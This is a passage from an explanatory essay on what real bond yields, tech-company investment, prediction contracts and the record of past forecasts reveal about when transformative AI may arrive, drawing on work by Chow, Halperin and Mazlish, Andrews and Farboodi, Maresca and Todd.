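A bond is a promise to make fixed payments. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until the last payment, so a lower price means a higher yield. Most yields are hard to interpret because they depend on inflation as well as growth. But the United States sells Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with official inflation. The yield on TIPS is a real interest rate, which is the return on lending after inflation.

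In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that real interest rates reflect investors' forecasts of transformative AI. Someone who expects AI to make them ten times as rich in a few years has little reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter much less to them later, and someone who expects AI to kill them has no reason to save at all. If many people held either expectation, they would lend less and try to borrow more, and real interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend.

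Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless. Faster growth would raise profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today. Share prices could therefore move in either direction even if investors were sure that AI was about to transform the economy.

Economists summarise the argument about saving in a rule:

r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²σ²

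- r is the real interest rate per year.
- ρ is impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later.
- γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar.
- g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person.
- δ is the yearly chance of human extinction.
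- σ² is the variance of growth, which measures how uncertain it is. This term lowers the rate because people who are unsure about the future save more in case it goes badly.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) count AI as transformative if it makes world output grow by more than 30% a year or causes extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no uncertainty or extinction risk, the rule gives a real rate of 3% when growth is 2% and 31% when growth is 30%. Real rates in their original data never exceeded 5%.

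They also tested whether growth and interest rates are connected in practice. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields have tended to come before faster growth over the following ten to twenty years. Forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, and none of those countries had anything like 30% growth in that time. The data therefore support the direction of the effect much better than its size at such high growth rates.

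Nobody can directly test how extinction risk affects interest rates. The closest evidence comes from people whose life expectancy changed. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

Growth doesn't raise interest rates in every model. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, growth that lifts everybody equally gives them no reason to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. A millionaire in 2050, for example, might still badly want more money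 if it could buy decades of healthy life. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) notes that the appendix to the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper acknowledges such exceptions. Extinction risk would raise rates even in these models.

### What a 3% yield can rule out

The 30-year real yield was 1.6% when Chow and colleagues first made their argument, and it has since nearly doubled. On 20 August 2026 the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at 2.973%, the highest yield since it resumed selling them in 2010 (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The ten-year yield in July was the highest at an auction since October 2008 (Enna, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*, 2026).

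A yield of 3% is what the rule gives for ordinary growth of 2%. The yield would be only slightly higher if investors gave transformative AI a 10% chance, so a 3% yield doesn't show that they give it no chance.

To see why, suppose that growth is 2% for ten years, then either stays there or jumps permanently to 30%. Keep ρ at 1% and γ at 1. Without the jump, a promise of $1 in thirty years is worth about 40.7 cents today. If the jump is certain, people will then be consuming nearly 500 times as much as they do today, so an extra dollar will hardly matter to them and the same promise is worth about 0.15 cents.

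At a 10% chance of the jump, the bond's price is the weighted average of those two values, or 36.6 cents. The yield at that price is 3.35%. Averaging the two yields instead would give 4.9%, which greatly overstates the effect.

| Chance of 30% growth from year ten | Price today of $1 in thirty years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.7 cents | 3.0% |
| 10% | 36.6 cents | 3.35% |
| 25% | 30.5 cents | 3.95% |
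| 50% | 20.4 cents | 5.3% |
| 90% | 4.2 cents | 10.6% |
| 100% | 0.15 cents | 21.7% |

The bond is worth almost nothing if the jump happens, so most of its price comes from the possibility that it doesn't. The added yield is therefore close to −ln(1 − p)/30, where p is the chance of the jump. Replacing the jump with extinction barely changes the added yield, because the bond would be worth nothing instead of 0.15 cents.

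Ordinary events move yields by as much as a small chance of AGI would. The yield on the 30-year TIPS rose by half a percentage point between February and August 2026, from 2.473% to 2.973%. Tipswatch attributes the rise mostly to the inflation shock from the war in Iran, along with heavier borrowing by governments and companies. In the worked example, raising the chance of the jump from zero to 14% would increase the yield by the same amount.

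Comparing bonds of different lengths helps a little. If the jump can't come before year ten, a ten-year bond should still yield 3%, so the gap between the ten-year and 30-year yields should grow with the chance of the jump. Yields at the July and August auctions also differed by about half a point. But investors usually want extra yield for tying up money longer, and nobody knows exactly how much of the gap that explains.

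Yields are much better evidence about timelines that make transformative AI nearly certain within thirty years. Chow and colleagues calculated that a 50% chance of arrival within five years, with the same yearly chance afterwards, would add 13 percentage points to the 30-year rate. A 50% chance within ten years would add 6.5 points. These increases are large because the chance that transformative AI does not arrive within thirty years is less than 2% on the first timeline and about 12% on the second. When they instead assumed a 10% chance by 2043, the rate rose by only half a point.

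Even a wide range of possible arrival dates can conflict with today's yields. Toby Ord's distribution, which has a median of 2038, gives a little over a one-in-three chance that transformative AI won't have arrived thirty years from now. If transformative AI brought 30% growth, the 30-year yield in the worked example would be a little over 6%. But Ord's milestone includes AI that only doubles the rate of technological progress, which could bring much less growth.

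The same is true of AGI that spreads slowly through the economy. A 50% chance of 5% growth from year ten would give a yield of only about 3.85%. Halperin said in March, in the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. He thinks yields mainly rule out confidence that extreme growth will come soon. So a forecast that AI will match top human experts in 2030 is consistent with bond yields if the forecaster also expects hospitals and insurers to take decades to adapt.

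### Yields around the release of new models

The level of bond yields reveals little about what investors think of AI, because so much else affects it. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi instead study how yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors take transformative AI seriously, a release that changes their view of AI progress should also change the price of government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI companies.

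Yields fell, typically starting two or three weeks before a release, and stayed lower for about six weeks after it. The average decline was more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) at some maturities.

To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each calendar year, and repeated their analysis 5,000 times. In a second test, they kept the real release dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in each direction. This preserves the clustering of releases that occurs when laboratories rush out a model because a rival has just released one, but they had to drop releases after early July 2025.

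They also used Metaculus to separate encouraging releases from disappointing ones. The site's median date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect on yields, after correcting for the many bonds they examined. Small probabilities are evidence of an effect.

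| Releases | Test | Three weeks before to three weeks after | Six weeks before to six weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Metaculus date moved earlier | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Metaculus date moved earlier | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Metaculus date moved later | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Metaculus date moved later | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

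The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and for releases that made forecasters expect AGI sooner. It is weaker for the claim that yields stayed down for six weeks. A separate test ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved. The two rankings were clearly related over the shorter period but not over the longer one.

The result doesn't depend on any single release, including those in March 2023, just after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. For longer-term bonds, it remained after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the mood of the news. The earlier version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and the encouraging releases of 2025 showed an effect in the same direction. The 2025 data are a useful check because they came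 after the original sample, although Andrews and Farboodi had also changed their method.

Yields usually started falling more than a week before a release, which is hard to explain. Some outside experts try models before the public does, but METR received GPT-4.5 only a week early. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed a clear pattern around the releases. It would be odd for AI news to move government bonds but not shares in the company that sells the chips, though investors may have already expected the profits and been surprised by something else.

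### Why yields might fall on good news about AI

Under the simple theory, yields should rise when AGI looks closer, but they fell. When Marginal Revolution posted the earlier abstract, it answered the question in the title with "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude nearly the opposite, that investors may take transformative AI seriously. They emphasise that yields moved, and are much less sure what the direction means.

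Under the simple model, taken literally, each release either lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly chance. In the first case, expected growth of 2% would have fallen to 0.5%. In the second, the yearly chance must have started at 2.9% or more, which compounds to nearly 60% over 30 years. It is very hard to believe that investors thought an extreme outcome was that likely at the end of 2022, when the 30-year real yield was only 1.6%.

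Andrews and Farboodi could partly test the second possibility. Extinction would make an ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one equally worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. But the ratio did change for longer-term bonds, so within their model, a falling chance of extinction or abundance can't be the whole explanation.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has a model in which AGI lowers interest rates because different people buy safe bonds and gain from AI. Suppose AI takes over most jobs, so that shareholders get much richer while workers with few shares lose their wages. Workers who expect this will want to save more and keep their savings somewhere safe. The growth rate in the rule above is then the growth those savers expect in their own consumption. If they expect it to fall by 2% a year, a ρ of 1% and a γ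 of 1 give a real rate of minus 1%, however fast the whole economy grows.

In Maresca's main calculation, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields at every maturity stay about the same or fall, even if AI spreads very quickly.

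A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reached the opposite result. In its model, households receive income from AI labour in proportion to their wealth when the technology arrives, so they compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. Lenders want a high rate because they give up the chance to hold productive capital at that point. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

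Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection about inequality and replied that wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices, so interest rates should rise even if only a minority expects to become extremely rich. They also thought growth of 30% would be impossible without benefiting nearly everyone. Their reply is strongest if future winners start borrowing against their gains now. If the winners can't tell in advance that they will win, or can't borrow much against shares that might collapse, anxious savers will have more influence on rates.

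Other economists have proposed further reasons for the falling yields. In Ricardo Caballero's model of an AI boom, wealthy investors save much of their gains, which increases the supply of money to lend. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron think that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, from the bond manager PIMCO, gives similar reasons for thinking that AI might lower rates over the medium term.

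Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the explanation based on government finances. If investors had come to see American debt as safer, the price of insurance against a default would probably have fallen around the releases, but it didn't change much. They also report that Daniel Björkegren, extending their work, found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That might fit Maresca's model if people expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but it could also be a coincidence in a small sample.

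None of these explanations shows why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the releases weren't really disappointing. The average probability on a different Metaculus question, about human-level AI before 2040, rose slightly even around the 13 releases that pushed back the forecast date for general AI. Almost all of that rise came from releases in 2022 and 2023. By autumn 2023 forecasters were consistently more than 95% sure, which left little room for later releases to raise the probability.

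If Maresca is right about who buys bonds, neither a 3% yield nor a 6% yield is much evidence about whether AGI will arrive early. Whether expecting AGI raises or lowers yields depends on who would gain from AI, which is no easier to predict than the date. The studies of model releases make the simple theory less convincing without establishing any of its rivals, so the level of yields should change a person's timeline only modestly.

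### What AI companies' spending implies

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate how large an AI boom would have to be to justify the spending planned by the five largest American technology firms. These firms put $380 billion into capital expenditure in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. They risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow enough to pay for it.

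The spending projected through 2027 fits a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. In the assumed scenario, a two-year period follows with a 50% chance each year of another increase of the same size. Depending on whether those increases occur, the American economy grows by an extra 5 to 58 percentage points in total by 2030, and AI makes up between 8% and 39% of it. Expected long-term growth is about 7% a year.

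Under the simple rule with γ at 1, interest rates would rise by about five percentage points if growth would otherwise be 2%. In their model, the safe rate rises by only half a point, because the boom is so uncertain that people also want to save in case it fails. The equity premium rises by about three points. Investors could therefore expect very rapid growth without moving bond yields more than they moved between February and August 2026.

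This estimates what would justify the spending, which may differ from what will happen. Managers might be too optimistic, or might be spending for fear of falling behind rivals, and in either case their spending would be weak evidence about growth. The estimate also doesn't give a date for AGI. But it shows that low bond yields and enormous spending on AI can come from people with compatible expectations.

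Halperin notes that AI companies' heavy borrowing to build data centres probably pushes interest rates up. A future rise in yields might therefore come from the construction boom, even if lenders expected it to end badly.

### Whether a believer in early AGI can profit

If investors are wrong about AGI, someone who knows better should be able to profit. Chow and colleagues suggested betting that real interest rates will rise, most simply by short selling long-term government bonds. A short seller borrows a bond, sells it, and hopes to buy it back at a lower price. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written about holding a short position in 30-year bonds.

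In the worked example, if investors raised their estimate of the chance of 30% growth from 10% to 50%, the price of a 30-year bond would fall by about 44%. Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-point rise in long-term rates would reduce the value of American government debt by at least $1 trillion. They found it hard to believe that professional investors would pass up such a large profit.

But to profit, a short seller has to hold the position until other investors come to agree. If the yield on that 30-year bond first fell by one percentage point, its price would rise by about 35%, and the broker would demand more cash or close the position. Yields tended to fall around the releases that made AGI look closer, so the short seller could have lost money just as the evidence for their view was growing. If Maresca's 2026 model is correct, the bet might lose money even if AGI arrives when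 the short seller expects.

The bet has probably done well so far. The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to nearly 3% in August 2026, which lowered bond prices considerably. War, inflation and borrowing explain at least part of that rise, so any profit doesn't show that the reasoning behind the bet was right.

The value of the bet also depends on when it pays. It never pays if AGI kills everyone before investors react, and if AGI makes everyone rich, the winnings arrive when they are least useful. In the worked example, people in the fast-growing economy consume about 270 times as much after thirty years as they would have without the jump, so with γ at 1 an extra dollar is worth only 1/270 as much to them. The most useful profits would come in the years before AGI, after other investors are convinced but before the economy has changed. Someone who expects AGI to surprise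 nearly everyone should expect few such years.

These limits also weaken the argument that prices must be right because the opportunity is so large. Chow and colleagues put privately held US government debt at about $17 trillion. A few believers can't move a market that large, and large funds have clients who might leave after several years of losses. Shares in AI companies are another way to bet on early AGI, and may also protect people whose jobs it threatens.

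People who expect AGI soon can gain from borrowing without convincing other investors. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and you can borrow $10 at a real rate of zero. Your expected repayment is only $5, because nobody will collect if humanity is extinct. Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists with short timelines could borrow this way to fund AI safety work now. However, hardly anyone can borrow as cheaply as the American government, and if AGI is late, borrowers must still repay the loan from an ordinary income.

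### What contracts on AGI can show

Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, much like de Finetti's tickets. A contract on AGI seems to avoid the difficulties of bonds because its price looks like a probability.

The price refers only to the event in the contract's rules, though. An exchange needs an event it can verify without settling what counts as AGI, such as an announcement by OpenAI that it has achieved it. OpenAI might announce this early to attract attention, or avoid the term for legal reasons long after its systems qualified. A trader who thinks AGI is very close could therefore reasonably bet against an announcement. Jensen Huang has already said that AGI exists, so a contract that accepted a statement from any technology executive would have paid out.

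Long contracts also tie up money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within four years, and you could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Even if you were sure the chance was 50%, the contract would be worth no more than about 43 cents to you, because 43 cents invested at 4% would grow to about 50 cents in four years.

This problem is worse when the event is unlikely. If you think the chance is 3%, the opposite contract, which pays $1 if AGI doesn't arrive, is worth 97 cents to you in four years but only 83 cents today. You would not bet against AGI unless a contract on its arrival cost more than about 17 cents, and you would not buy that contract for more than 2.6 cents. Between those prices you have no reason to trade, so enthusiasts could hold the price at 15 cents without anyone finding it worthwhile to bet against them. An exchange can shrink this gap by paying interest on the money it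 holds.

A 15-cent price on a four-year AGI contract is therefore weak evidence that the chance is 15% rather than 3%. A contract that ends next month ties up money only briefly, so its price is a better guide to what traders expect, but it covers too short a period to help much in forecasting when AGI will arrive. Changes in the price of a long contract can still be informative, especially if they follow news and the contract's rules stay the same.

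Metaculus avoids the problem of tied-up money because its users don't stake any. But that also means nobody can profit from correcting a bad forecast, and Andrews and Farboodi expect its dates to react to news more slowly than financial prices. Chow and colleagues would like widely traded contracts on long-term economic growth. These would measure AI's effects without requiring agreement on what AGI is, although a buyer might still wait ten years to be paid.

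## What the record of past forecasts shows

Bond yields reveal so little about when AGI will arrive that anyone who needs a date has to rely on somebody's judgement, so it helps to know whose judgement has been good so far. We can't yet check forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But people have been predicting human-level AI since 1950, and many recent forecasts of smaller steps, such as test scores and company revenue, can now be checked.

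### Old predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If a predictor had named a year with 50% likelihood, Armstrong used that year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median answer from a group of experts. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about AI slightly below or far above human level, because there were about as many of one kind as of the other.

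The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more, but 34 of the 95 were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. That is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important, and late enough that few people will still be asking about the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age, and found little support for it. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

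The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' dates looked like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them, the groups looked quite different.

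| Who made the prediction | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from very few predictions. They also don't show that AGI researchers know more, since people who think AGI is far away are less likely to spend their careers on it.

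Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and the range of years ahead at which they had placed AI was much like that of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions suffer from the same errors. However, only fairly short-range predictions could have failed by then. A 1970 prediction that AI would take a century, for example, can't fail until 2070.

Their point about feedback has held up better. Experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, but people who predict AGI don't find out for decades, if ever. Armstrong's follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examines five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. It concludes that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

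### The researcher surveys, rescored

AI Impacts' surveys provide some of the missing feedback, because Katja Grace asked researchers about 32 narrower milestones as well as human-level AI. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), Alexander graded the answers from 2016, and they looked very accurate. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers had correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023. Their only serious miss was the video game Angry Birds, where they had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by then.

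Grace asked the same questions in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were poor. By June 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median forecast date. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached that early. They expected a program to beat champion poker players in 2027, though one had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, reached five more milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years.

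The timing of Alexander's grading made the 2022 group's forecasts look somewhat worse than they were. The group's earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so in June 2023 a milestone could have arrived early but could not yet be late. The timing doesn't explain the eight big surprises, because if each of the 32 milestones had a 10% chance of arriving that early, only about three should have.

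Alexander suspects that respondents mostly chose a number of years that sounded right, such as three for an easy task and fifty for a hard one. If they had always named the same number of years, their forecast dates would have been six years later in 2022 than in 2016, and if they had kept their original dates, there would have been no shift. The median shift was three years. On this account, the 2016 researchers were lucky that AI reached the tasks that sounded moderately hard after about the number of years they had named.

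A detailed model doesn't necessarily give a more stable date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast a median arrival date of 2052 for human-level AI, based on the computing power it would need. Two years later she moved the median to 2040, partly because GPT models were more impressive than she had expected. Scott Alexander had hoped that an explicit model would be less sensitive to the latest news.

### Superforecasters and experts since 2022

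In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers, including four about AI passing difficult tests. The table shows the probability each group had given the actual result.

| Result | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
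|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. But both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

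People who follow AI closely did better when they forecast one year ahead. Epoch AI reports on a survey about 2025 with 421 respondents, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
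| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The error in the revenue forecast is striking for a group so convinced that AI would matter. The organisers had given respondents an outdated starting figure, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. But that doesn't fully explain the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19 billion.

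### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics accused him of believing the industry's hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that he was too cautious. He had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025 so he could compare his forecasts with those of other experts, superforecasters and the public.

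| Question | Panel's forecasts | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | Experts 14%; all three groups well below 23% | 23% | At least 33% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below 32% | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours; superforecasters 3.5; public 3 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
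| Revenue run rate, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic | $225 billion for frontier AI | About $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

The programming result is somewhat uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a score of 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while Todd says that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set has only 15 problems, so each one is worth nearly seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three. Still, the experts had not expected 33% until the end of 2030.

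FrontierMath has changed somewhat since people made forecasts about it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says an update in June corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Some correct answers may have been marked wrong before the update, so some of the later rise in scores could come from better marking. But that can't explain why the typical forecaster missed by more than sixty points.

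The best published time horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey. Less than three weeks later, Claude Mythos Preview passed the public's end-of-year forecast and came close to those of the experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters predicted a slightly longer horizon than experts did, so Todd's ranking, which puts superforecasters behind experts, doesn't hold for every question.

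The superforecasters' revenue forecast has already proved too low. Todd's revenue forecast is the only one of his forecasts that he thinks may turn out too high.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big an improvement as one from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer.

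FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, about five doublings of the odds of a correct answer. They then rose to 94% by September 2026, about four and a half more doublings. Measured this way, AI progressed only slightly faster in 2026 than in 2025, even though the 94% score astonished people who had expected about 30%.

Forecasters were still underestimating AI progress as late as May 2026. On Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction market that uses play money, traders gave a 4% chance that AI would score at least 90% on FrontierMath's hardest problems by the end of the year. They thought a score of 60–70% was most likely. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for its model GPT-6 Astra.

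Todd graded his own forecasts and chose which ones to write about. He covers only about 18 months of unusually rapid progress, a period that would make anyone who expected AI to move quickly look accurate. But the institute's own pages support his main conclusion, and he reports forecasts on which he did badly.

Todd's most dramatic example, from mathematics, shouldn't count yet. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts were more optimistic, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which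 describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and Todd says this could take several years. If they find a serious mistake, all of these forecasts will still be open.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some well-known people have expected too much of AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 public predictions. Five had come due by September, and it marks four of those as missed. The one that succeeded was Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site selects the loudest predictions, so this one-in-five success rate is not a reliable guide to forecasts in general.

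In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Between 2014 and 2023 the number of American radiologists grew by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024. This growth shows that his career advice was bad, but it is weaker evidence about how well software can read a scan, because a hospital may need radiologists for other work or to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

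Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. He didn't specify a test, but Dario Amodei, who is optimistic about AI progress, said in February 2026 that AI able to match Nobel Prize winners in every field did not exist yet.

Amodei's own missed forecast is more informative because it included a number. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September it wasn't, at least across the software industry. By February 2026 he was claiming 90% for Anthropic alone, though the company's later figure for merged code was lower. So even at a company with strong reasons to use AI for programming, the forecast seems to have come true several months late, if at all.

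Todd thinks that AI executives have been only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they promise within six months will take six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast fits this rule if only Anthropic is counted. Hinton's doesn't, since it still looks wrong about jobs after ten years, though he was a researcher and not the head of a company. Executives' forecasts about what AI will be able to do in their own laboratories therefore deserve more trust than their forecasts about other workplaces.

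### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it describes events month by month and gives many numbers. When its authors first graded the scenario, they estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of its pace. By the summer of 2026 they had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%, according to Todd. He considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed.

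A year of the scenario takes about 18.5 months in reality at 65% of the predicted pace, and between 13 and 17 months at 70–90%. The scenario has AI becoming a superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the newer estimate of 70–90%, that would happen between about June 2027 and January 2028.

This is a good result for a scenario that many readers thought absurd, but a single figure for the pace of progress leaves out large differences. The scenario's leading AI company has a revenue run rate of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, even though overall progress was slower. The authors also graded their own work, and they had to use judgement to decide how far events had progressed through the story.

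The most controversial part of *AI 2027* covers events that have not happened yet. Its later chapters depend on AI taking over AI research and speeding it up enormously, which might not happen even if the first 18 months went almost exactly as described.

### Why good benchmark forecasts may not mean good AGI dates

A forecaster who was right about FrontierMath, Cybench and time horizons has really been right about fewer than three things. When developers train a better model, it usually improves on all of these tests at once. If n outcomes each have a correlation of ρ with one another, they contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

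effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between outcomes is, for illustration, 0.7, four outcomes provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones. Ten provide only about as much as 1.4, so adding more benchmarks hardly helps.

There are often few forecasts to judge, too. Todd says that the outcome fell within his stated range for three of his five formal forecasts, and that the other two forecasts were much too low. If each range was meant to have an 80% chance of containing the outcome, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about 26% of the time, even if the five outcomes were independent.

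Almost all of these forecasts looked ahead three years or less, and skill at that range may not extend to forecasts twenty years out. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their views about the risk of human extinction and other long-term dangers. In Epoch AI's survey about 2025, accuracy also had little to do with whether people expected human-level AI before or after 2030.

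The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares people and AI systems on the institute's own forecasting test, where the best systems' results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that most of the questions resolved so far are short-range ones with plenty of data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the objection is reasonable. It applies equally to the superforecasters' estimate of 2047 for AGI, because their reputation also comes from short-range questions.

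Benchmark scores also tend to rise before AI changes much outside the tests. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. *Hurtling through 2026*, a check on predictions made for this year, considers whether AI can organise a birthday party for about 20 children, including the invitations, food and piñata. AI seems to have every skill this requires, but people don't seem to be using it this way. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could have predicted both the excellent test scores and the limited use.

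Revenue is partly an exception, because customers were paying for AI much sooner than forecasters expected. This counts against the view that AI would impress in tests but find few buyers. It doesn't show how close AI is to doing whole jobs, since a company may pay for a tool that makes its programmers faster and still need all of them.

### Why Metaculus moved later

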